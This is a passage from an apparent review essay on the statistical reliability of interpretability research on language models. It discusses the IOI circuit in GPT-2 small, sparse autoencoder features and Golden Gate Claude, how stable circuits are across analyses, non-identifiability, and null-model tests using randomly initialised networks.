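The team also tested a much smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups, no heads that push against the answer and fewer of the supporting heads. It matched the full model at least as well as the larger circuit did, with a gap of only about 0.1. The team therefore couldn't tell from a high faithfulness score which heads belonged in the circuit.

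The team also left all of GPT-2 small's MLPs running. Each layer has an MLP alongside its attention heads, and it processes the information at each word separately. When the team knocked out every MLP except the first, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The circuit's 26 heads thus describe how information moves between words, but much of the computation happens outside them.

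The hardest test was completeness. If the circuit contains everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have about the same effect on both. This held when the team removed heads at random or as a whole group, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the removals that would make the circuit and the full model differ most, they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. They reported this failure in the paper's main text and acknowledged in its introduction that the circuit did not pass the most challenging tests.

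Another result is more impressive than the faithfulness score because it tested a risky prediction about a new kind of sentence, whereas the prompts for the faithfulness test came from the same templates the team had used to find the circuit. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. The share was 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The team concedes that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

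### Many prompts, one model

The study looks very large or very small depending on what one counts:

| Level | Number sampled |
|---|---|
| Behaviours | 1 |
| Sentence templates | 15, each with the names in either order |
| Prompts | 100,000 to measure performance, and just over 200 pairs for each patching score |
| Networks | 1, with a preliminary look at a second |
| Training runs of the main network | 1 |
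| Teams of analysts | 1 |

A few templates can produce a large number of prompts. With 15 templates, two orders and 100 names, there are 297,000 possible prompts, even without changing the place or the object.

More prompts make the average for this model on these templates more precise, but they don't show whether another model would give the same answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a certain kind of head matters across networks in general. They test $m$ networks, with a fresh set of $t$ templates for each network and $p$ prompts for each template. The variance of their estimate is

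$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{network}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{mt} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{mtp}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is how much the result varies at that level. Say that all three are 1 (an invented figure). With one network, 15 templates and about 100,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.03, and nearly all of it comes from having only one network. With ten networks, 15 templates each and ten prompts per template, the standard error is 0.33, even though the researcher has used only 1,500 prompts. Running 100,000 prompts through one network is a bit like asking one person about their mood 100,000 times. It would be an excellent way to learn about that person.

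This isn't a flaw if the claim is only about GPT-2 small, since everyone who downloads that model gets the same weights. Wang and colleagues mostly limited their claim to that model. It becomes a problem when readers take the circuit to show how language models in general handle such sentences.

Researchers also keep returning to the same case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) again studies GPT-2 small on IOI, because the answer is a single word, the templates are easy to vary and earlier findings are available for comparison. These reasons are sensible, but they resemble why so many depression researchers studied 5-HTTLPR, which was easy to measure and already had a literature. Even a hundred papers on IOI in GPT-2 small would provide evidence about only one model and one task.

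AI systems could cheaply add more analysts, but those analysts may not be independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including the name movers, from memory. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, though the team was from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. If an AI system like this "rediscovers" the circuit, that is poor evidence that the circuit is right.

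### A feature and its best examples

Claims about sparse autoencoder (SAE) features usually rest instead on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. The paper introduced the Golden Gate Bridge feature with snippets from the 20 texts that activated it most, all of which mentioned the bridge.

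The top 20 texts can be a poor guide to the rest. If a feature is active on 10,000 texts, the top 20 are only the most extreme 0.2%. So Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 texts fitted the feature's description. The texts with strong activations fitted very well, while those with weaker activations included some about other bridges and tourist attractions.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that by these same ratings the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares naming a feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that strong activations deserve more weight because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. That seems right, but it supports the narrower claim that the feature stands for the bridge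 when it is very active.

In this case the sample was one feature from one SAE trained on one layer of one model. Templeton and colleagues write that they picked their opening examples for being easy to interpret, and that these aren't representative. A few good examples are enough for their aim of showing that interpretable features exist, but they can't show what most of the 34 million features are like. About 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words).

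### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic let anyone chat for 24 hours with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had turned this feature up. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

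The demonstration showed that changing this direction in the activations changes what the model writes, which top examples can't show. Anthropic wrote that being able to find and alter such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work. But the company had held the feature at about ten times its normal maximum, according to the LessWrong post, and a feature's effect at that strength may reveal little about what it does in ordinary text. Everyone who chatted with the model was also testing the same feature, which Anthropic had chosen because it worked well.

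Five months later, Anthropic published a more systematic test, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Its researchers took 29 features related to social bias and politics, turned each one up and down, and measured the effect on standard sets of questions. Some effects matched the features' labels. For example, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers much more often.

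Others were surprising. The same feature shifted the model's answers about immigration by about 22 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a feature that was supposed to be about immigration. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the score for age bias by 13%, more than it raised the score for gender bias. Anthropic concluded that the texts in which a feature is active don't reliably predict what happens when someone turns it up. Golden Gate Claude couldn't have shown this, because the label and the effect happened to match in that case.

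### A more recent case

Newer methods can handle much larger models, but researchers still present their results mostly as selected examples. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They built a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and used it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another on the way to one particular answer. They then grouped related features by hand and tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in the real model.

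The team prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. To test this, the team turned down the Texas features and turned up California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than Golden Gate Claude, because the explanation predicted a specific new answer and the prediction could have failed in many ways.

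Lindsey and colleagues are also unusually open about how often their method works. They estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes and as a biased sample. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they looked at, but they can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the other half or their tools missed the planning.

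The estimate of a quarter is informal, and the people who built the method decided which results counted as satisfying. It is still very useful, because readers of candidate gene papers had no way of knowing how many analyses had failed for each one that worked. A failed graph usually means that the researchers couldn't make sense of the computation. Unlike a null result in genetics, it isn't evidence against the mechanisms they found elsewhere. But those findings may not generalise, since the quarter of prompts that the method can handle may involve simpler computations than the rest.

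### What researchers usually report

Lindsey and colleagues may be more candid than most. The best figures on reporting habits come from genomics, where biologists train neural networks to make predictions from DNA and similar data, and use interpretability methods to study what the networks have learned. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, analysed 3,575 such papers from 2010 to 2025. They found that 86% used a single interpretability method, without comparing it with others or justifying the choice. Nearly half relied on looking at the output and judging whether it made sense, and only about 100 (2.81%) tested an interpretation with a laboratory experiment. Most papers presented one to three successes, and typically didn't mention whether the researchers had looked at other cases or whether any had failed.

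They used a language model to extract this information, but when one of them checked 100 papers by hand, the results matched the model's 98% of the time. A bigger limitation is that most of these papers use methods that score a network's inputs, for example by how much each letter of DNA affects a prediction, and few look for circuits. The survey is therefore good evidence about a neighbouring field but weaker evidence about research on language models.

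Zhou and colleagues also show why one to three successes are weak evidence. They tested five popular methods on networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, using more than 88,000 sequences with known binding sites. All five methods did reasonably well for the protein CTCF but nearly always highlighted the wrong place for two others, SP1 and TBP. Even so, it was easy to find individual sequences where a method looked right. If a method succeeds on 5% of sequences, a researcher who looks through 60 of them will find about three good examples, enough for a typical paper.

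### Four different claims

People often confuse four claims about a network: that someone can read a property from its activations, that the network uses that property, that a certain part of the network causes a behaviour, and that a proposed explanation is the actual mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions and shows that neuroscientists had to learn them too.

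A successful probe shows only that a property can be read from a network's activations, a limitation that Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that networks encode grammatical properties even when these are useless for the task they learned. Similarly, scientists can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many visual areas of the brain, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise the object.

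To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to change that property and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues did this with the four heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These heads carry two clues, the repeated name and its position in the sentence. Reversing the name clue lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position clue lowered it to −0.99, which means the model now gave "John" the higher logit. The model therefore uses both clues, but position has the larger effect.

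Showing that a part causes a behaviour is difficult because the rest of the system can react to the experiment. Someone who had only knocked out the three name movers and seen a 5% drop might have concluded that they hardly matter. An experiment can also make a part seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain area stopped the birds from singing properly, whereas birds with permanent damage to that area soon recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other areas connected to the silenced one.

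A claim about the mechanism has to explain how the parts work together and hold up against rival explanations. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, mice were preparing to make a movement, and the two halves of the brain might have held the plan separately or needed each other to hold it. After experimenters silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but this didn't happen after they silenced both. This suggested that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

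By this standard, the top examples for the Golden Gate Bridge feature show that the bridge is readable from the model's activations, and Golden Gate Claude shows that the feature can cause the model to write about the bridge. Neither shows what the feature does when someone asks for directions in San Francisco. The IOI study goes much further because it traces several steps and tests how they connect. But the failed completeness test and the unexplained MLPs mean it doesn't explain the whole mechanism, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

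### Why small case studies are still worth doing

Closely studying a few examples is a good way to find a hypothesis to test. Lindsey and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, guessing the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. They had expected Claude to choose its rhymes only when it reached the end of the line, but they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began. They point out that they hadn't preregistered their guesses, but it's hard to see how they could have been looking for a result that contradicted what they expected.

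Wang and colleagues make a similar case by comparing their study to biologists' work on model organisms, such as fruit flies, which often leads to discoveries about other species. They unexpectedly found backup heads, which showed that judging a component by removing it can mislead researchers. Lan and colleagues, who want stricter standards, agree that free exploration suited the field when it was young, but think it now has enough experience to start setting rules for experiments.

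This defence works only if people treat the results as hypotheses. Caspi's team also called for replication before anyone drew clinical conclusions from their 2003 paper, but a few years later lawyers were using such findings in murder trials. Interpretability researchers have a big advantage, because a first check can be quick. Wang and colleagues checked their explanation of GPT-2 small against GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model. There too, a small number of heads directly affected the answer, but some of them didn't focus on either of the two names, so the explanation did not simply carry over.

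## Do different analyses of the same model find the same circuit?

Different analyses of the same model usually pick out different edges, even when they use the same task and software. It is less clear how much this matters, because two circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same computation.

A circuit's faithfulness score, the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces, can depend heavily on which reasonable method researchers use to disable the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had credited the IOI circuit with 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rechecked the circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Researchers can disable whole attention heads or only the edges between them, and they can replace a head's output with its average over many prompts or with its output on one other prompt. Some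 combinations of these choices scored the circuit above 100%, meaning that it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others scored it below 0%, meaning that it favoured the wrong name.

The faithfulness score also depended on whether researchers averaged the logit differences before computing a percentage, or computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. In an invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, which makes the circuit 89% faithful. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Miller and colleagues also got a much higher score for the real circuit when they computed the percentages first.

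Some of these choices change which question the analysis answers. Replacing a head's output with zeros destroys even the information that a name should come next, while replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information, because a name should come next in all of them. So using zeros finds the parts that make the model output a name at all, while using averages finds only the parts that determine which name. Miller and colleagues checked this on tiny networks built from known programs. Three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly, as long as the definition of "correct" assumed the same kind of replacement as the search.

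Two analysts who find different circuits may therefore both be right about slightly different tasks. But often no choice is clearly correct, which gives interpretability researchers much the same freedom that candidate gene researchers had in choosing measures of stress and depression.

### Two measures of disagreement

The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in either one:

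$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 10 edges that share 5 have 15 distinct edges in total, so their index is 5/15, or 0.33. The index also falls when circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, their index is only 0.1.

The flip rate compares conclusions instead of edges. A specification is one complete set of the choices an analyst must make, such as the metric, the threshold and the type of patching. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications, picked at random, yield different claims. If $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ the number that yield claim $c$, it is

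$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose that of ten specifications, five support one claim, three support a second and two support a third. The ten specifications form 45 pairs. Of these, 14 agree (10 in the first group, 3 in the second and 1 in the third) and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69. Although half of the specifications support the leading claim, two analysts who picked different specifications at random would disagree about 69% of the time.

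### Changing the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like a poll result. Different samples of prompts should give somewhat different circuits. The researchers measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion weights. The tasks were choosing a verb to match a singular or plural noun, completing a date range with a later year, and IOI.

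They searched for circuits with a fast method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of patching the edges one at a time. To simulate new samples, they drew prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They made 100 datasets this way and repeated the whole search on each.

The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, this means about 72% of each one's edges also appear in the other. When the team paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.80.

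These averages combine very different results across models and tasks. On IOI, the index was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 for the Llama version trained to follow instructions. On the verb task, the analyses found the same circuit in GPT-2 small every time, but the index was only 0.66 and 0.69 for the Llama models.

One cause is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With the fast method, it was often larger than the average. The search then keeps or drops each edge, so a small change in an edge's estimated effect can remove it from the circuit.

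The larger models' circuits were often poor as well as unstable. On IOI, the circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full Llama-3.2-1B model on 66% of prompts, and their overlap was 0.39. When the team generated new datasets, the circuits disagreed with the model on only 15% of prompts, and their overlap was 0.86. On this task at least, the circuits were unstable mainly when the search had failed to find a good one. This instability is still a problem for anyone using the method, but it doesn't mean that the larger model has many good circuits.

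Disagreement between circuits found with different settings is harder to dismiss. The team searched for the date-range circuit in the instruction-following Llama model with seven combinations of settings, then compared the most typical circuit with the other six. Five of the six were about as accurate as the typical one, with outputs that differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts. Yet their overlap with the typical circuit ranged from 0.09, or 3 shared edges out of 35, to 0.57. The team also reports an overlap of 0.07 on IOI, but those two circuits shared 1 edge out of 14 and both got most prompts wrong.

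The searches repeatedly selected edges from the same small set, however. When the team varied many settings at once for the date-range task in GPT-2 small, 330 circuits drew on only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and one edge appeared in 92% of the circuits. Some parts of a circuit may be much more reliable than the circuit as a whole.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Even the IOI circuits from GPT-2 small, researchers' favourite example, would fail this test because their index is 0.67.

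### Thousands of reasonable analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether circuits are reliable enough to use in legal documents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. A company might offer a circuit as evidence of how its system works, but Mahale argues that it would be useful only if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would produce a compatible account.

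The study covered IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale took every setting from published software and combined them into a grid of specifications. The grid varied the search method, how edges were disabled, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording and the random seed. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how many of the model's components it involved. Mahale recorded the program and analysis plan before the main run.

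The plan contained 18,480 specifications. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. About half of these produced no circuit that met the threshold, so the results come from the other 7,561.

The statements flipped in 73% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41% of specifications, described a circuit spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers. Standardising the metric lowered the flip rate to 59%, and standardising any other single choice made less difference. The random seed had little effect.

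Mahale proposes that a company be allowed to file a claim only if a large enough share of reasonable specifications support it. The most lenient version of the rule requires 80%, and the leading claim had 41%. Even a simplified statement for people affected by a decision, with only two possible versions, reached 73%.

These numbers were calculated as if analysts were equally likely to choose any specification. Analysts tend to copy each other's defaults, so they would probably agree more often than the grid suggests, but agreement that comes from copying is poor evidence that they are right. The results also overrepresent one of the four metrics. It nearly always produced a circuit, while the other three failed to do so 63% to 78% of the time, so it accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

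### How much of this is circuit size?

The circuits in the study ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the analyst's choices determined their size indirectly. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell from 73% to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42%, so the searches had found something real about the model. Also removing size from the wording of the statement made almost no difference.

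The 27% still understates the flip rate, because it includes very large circuits, which touch almost every component. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges produced the same statement. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, Mahale's figures imply a flip rate of about 45% at a given size.

Random circuits with 1,000 edges or more also produced a single statement, because they included all 156 of the model's heads and MLPs. This is a weakness in the proposed rule for filing claims, since a claim would pass even if a company's searches returned only large random circuits, as every specification would agree.

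Differences in circuit size also explain much of the low overlap. The median Jaccard index was 0.04, but if one circuit is at least 25 times as large as another, their index can't exceed 0.04 even when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Going by the number of circuits at each size, about 47% of all pairs differed by at least that much. The median therefore mostly reflects how much the circuits differed in size, and is weak evidence about whether they included the same parts of the model.

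The study's best-supported result is that an analyst's settings can change a simple claim about where in the model a behaviour happens. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper came out.

### Different edges, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied how five language models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, copy a word. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target.

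The team varied how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture. They ran three searches for each, with new prompts every time, and found 75 circuits in total. Their search method, ACDC, tests edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the output.

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. The average overlap was 0.79 within bands and 0.76 between them in the smallest model, and 0.39 and 0.37 in the largest. The differences in edges between bands are therefore weak evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges turned up in all three searches.

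Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. For each model, they started with the edges that appeared for all five word groups and added the edges unique to one group. The average improvement on the other groups was 81% to 97% as large as the improvement on that group, which suggests that the added edges were mostly not specialised for it. Edges that appeared for at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest.

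The team also replaced the full models' activations at the last word with those from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that their tests could have detected a difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. Depending on the first symbol in the prompt, the network had to copy an earlier item or look up a memorised answer. Seven networks learned both rules. The team confirmed that six of these used different parts for the two rules, and their tests detected the difference in all six. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and edges unique to one rule did not help the network with the other.

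A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Edges unique to one word group's circuit helped with other groups 94% to 99% as much as with their own. But the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, while those found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The team attributes the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

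The choice of test also mattered here. Keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of the shared core by up to 85 percentage points. In the IOI circuit, though, Miller and colleagues found that keeping only the selected edges gave the higher faithfulness score, so researchers can't assume that one test is always stricter.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

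Mahale calls this work the strongest objection to the grid study. If different circuits are just different samples of one mechanism, a high flip rate only reflects which sample each analyst happened to get. Mahale replies that the circuits in the grid didn't behave alike. They agreed 60% of the time on whether a prompt's answer was right or wrong, about what chance would produce.

This argument rests on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

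$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two circuits agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each circuit gets 90% of prompts right. With unrelated errors, both would be right on 81% of prompts and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% and kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. In Mahale's study, kappa was 0.015.

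But the same measure gives a similar result for circuits that Makou and colleagues consider interchangeable. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands and near zero for pairs from the same band. Circuits from the same band are for similar words, so it would be strange if they were the least alike.

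The likely reason is that the same-band pairs came from different sets of prompts. If the team scored each circuit on its own set, even two identical circuits would have a kappa near zero, because one circuit's errors would be unrelated to the other's. The grid study may have the same problem. Its random seed determined which prompts an analysis used, and the paper doesn't specify whether both circuits in a pair were scored on the same ones. If they weren't, the low kappa can't show whether the circuits' mechanisms differ.

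Many of the grid's circuits were also too inaccurate to represent a mechanism. The smallest were right about 51% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two names. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large circuits that were right 95% of the time, so inaccuracy can't explain all of the low agreement, although differences in the prompts could.

The evidence that different circuits are equivalent has gaps too. Two circuits can score equally well on new words while using different steps. Swapping activations gives better evidence, but it shows only that a model treats rare and common words alike, which isn't surprising for a task that only involves copying. It doesn't show that any two circuits for the same task are equivalent.

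The two studies also changed different things:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | IOI |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Search method, way of disabling edges, corrupted prompts, metric, threshold, wording and seed |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model | From about 51% to 95% of prompts |
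| Test of function | Performance on other words, and swapped activations | Whether two circuits were right on the same prompts |

Makou and colleagues mostly kept their method the same. When they switched to a gradient-based search, closer to the ones in Mahale's grid, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, the gradient-based circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits with the same number of edges. The gradient-based search needed up to five times as many edges to reach even half of the full model's accuracy.

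Both studies may therefore be right. Makou and colleagues have good evidence that a difference in edges doesn't establish a difference in mechanism. Mahale has good evidence that different settings would lead an analyst to file different statements, but not that those statements describe different mechanisms. "Mainly early layers" and "mainly late layers" could each describe part of the same process, since Wang and colleagues' account of IOI starts with detecting the repeated name and ends with heads in late layers that copy the other name. An auditor who received only one statement would still be misled.

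A fairer test would score accurate circuits of equal size from Mahale's grid on the same prompts. Researchers could then check whether an intervention that changes one circuit's answers has the same effect in the others.

### When more data can't settle the question

Some disagreement comes from small samples and rough estimates, and better data should reduce it. But sometimes several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well, which makes the correct one non-identifiable.

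Méloux, Portet and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check completely. They trained one to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both procedures give the right output for all four possible pairs of inputs, so you can't tell from the outputs alone which one a network uses.

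The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The team tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then found an average of about 536 ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logical steps such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. Each interpretation was consistent with how activity passed from one neuron to the next.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible procedures and looking for places in the network that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps. They tested whether changing a step in the procedure and making the matching change in the network always led to the same output. Both procedures passed, with 159 perfect matches between them. The interventions therefore didn't single out one explanation either, even though intervening in a network usually gives better evidence than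 just observing it.

The totals overstate the problem. Five neurons that can each be read in four ways have 1,024 combined readings, many of which differ only slightly. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible when they place the same procedure in different neurons. But they did find different procedures, and two are enough to make their point.

More data can't help because neither explanation predicts it better than the other. In terms of odds, for explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ and independent results $D_1$ to $D_n$,

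$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(D_i \mid E_1)}{P(D_i \mid E_2)}$$

In the earlier example, a positive result from a candidate gene study multiplied the odds of a real effect by only about 1.8, but ten independent, honestly reported positive results would multiply them by about 357. If two explanations predict every result equally well, however, each result multiplies the odds between them by 1, so no number of results will change those odds.

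Méloux and colleagues (2026) distinguish instability, where the circuit found varies between analyses, from non-identifiability, where many circuits explain the model's behaviour equally well. Instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. Circuits may vary because the sample of prompts was too small, which more prompts would fix. A search could also return the same circuit every time when many others are equally good explanations, because its rules always favour that one.

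To choose between explanations, researchers need either a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, or a stricter definition of a good explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. It is also hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation because it needs one extra neuron.

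Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large language model, so it isn't known how far these results apply to such models. In the small networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have far more to learn than one logical function, so they may have fewer equally good explanations for each task than their size would suggest.

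When a network has several explanations, someone who only wants to predict or control its output can use any that does this reliably. Méloux and colleagues accept prediction and control as reasonable goals. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for a company that tells a regulator how its system reaches decisions, because the company's evidence may support another account equally well.

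## Do the methods report structure in networks that have learned nothing?

Several popular methods do find structure in untrained networks, at least by the scores researchers usually report. Researchers can test a method by running the whole analysis on a null model, a comparison system that certainly lacks the mechanism in question, and checking whether it still produces an explanation. For a neural network, the usual null model is the same network with random weights. If a method explains the random network as well as the trained one, its success on the trained network is no evidence that it found something the network learned.

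The dead salmon was a null model for brain imaging, since its brain could not have responded to photographs. Bennett, Baird and colleagues point out in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009) that a typical scan covers about 130,000 small cubes of brain, called voxels. At a threshold of 0.001 per voxel, chance alone would produce about 130 false positives.

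*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 brain-imaging studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction for multiple tests. When Bennett's team made this correction, no active areas remained in the salmon. People often cite the salmon as proof that brain scans are unreliable, but *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, points out that this misreads the study.

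In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. They replaced networks' learned weights with random ones, and some kinds of map barely changed. A map can look convincing because it traces the outline of, say, a bird, and that outline is in the picture whatever the network's weights are.

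### How to run the test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a statistical test. The researcher chooses a null model and a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. They then draw $B$ random versions of the null model, run the same analysis on each, and count how many score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results at least as strong as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

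The extra 1s count the real network as one of the draws. If it is no different from the random ones, it is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so with 20 random networks it has a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. The p-value can then be as low as 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But if one random network matches the real result, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, up to four can match it and the p-value is still below 0.05.

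That is enough for a single test. Someone who tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and corrects for the number of tests as geneticists do, needs a p-value of about 0.00035, which takes nearly 2,900 random networks. Comparing the best head in the real network with the best head in each random one needs fewer random networks, because it turns 144 tests into one. The same principle applies to any other search. A researcher who tried ten layers and three metrics on the real network and reported the best combination has to try all thirty combinations on every random network and use the best result from each.

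### Probes on a random BERT

The paper's first example is a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then checked whether the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the reviews were favourable or hostile. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. These resemble the activity in the salmon's brain, and the researchers don't expect them to survive a correction for multiple tests. They also trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted sentiment with some success.

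A probe can do this because the random network still receives real sentences. The network gives each word its own fixed set of random numbers, so the average for a sentence carries traces of the words in it. Enough of this information survives the random layers for the probe to learn that "awful" tends to appear in hostile reviews.

For the full test, the team used 1,000 sentences and compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions, although the gap grew in the later layers. Most researchers would have compared the probes only with guessing and taken the result as strong evidence that BERT represents sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since averaging the activations may discard much of what the later layers compute.

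Trained models did better on other properties. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random versions, but this advantage was much smaller than BERT's advantage over always guessing the most common label. The team also tested a claim that language models contain a map of the world, by training probes to predict latitude and longitude from Pythia-160m's representations of place names. This time they kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word as it enters the network, and randomised only the later layers.

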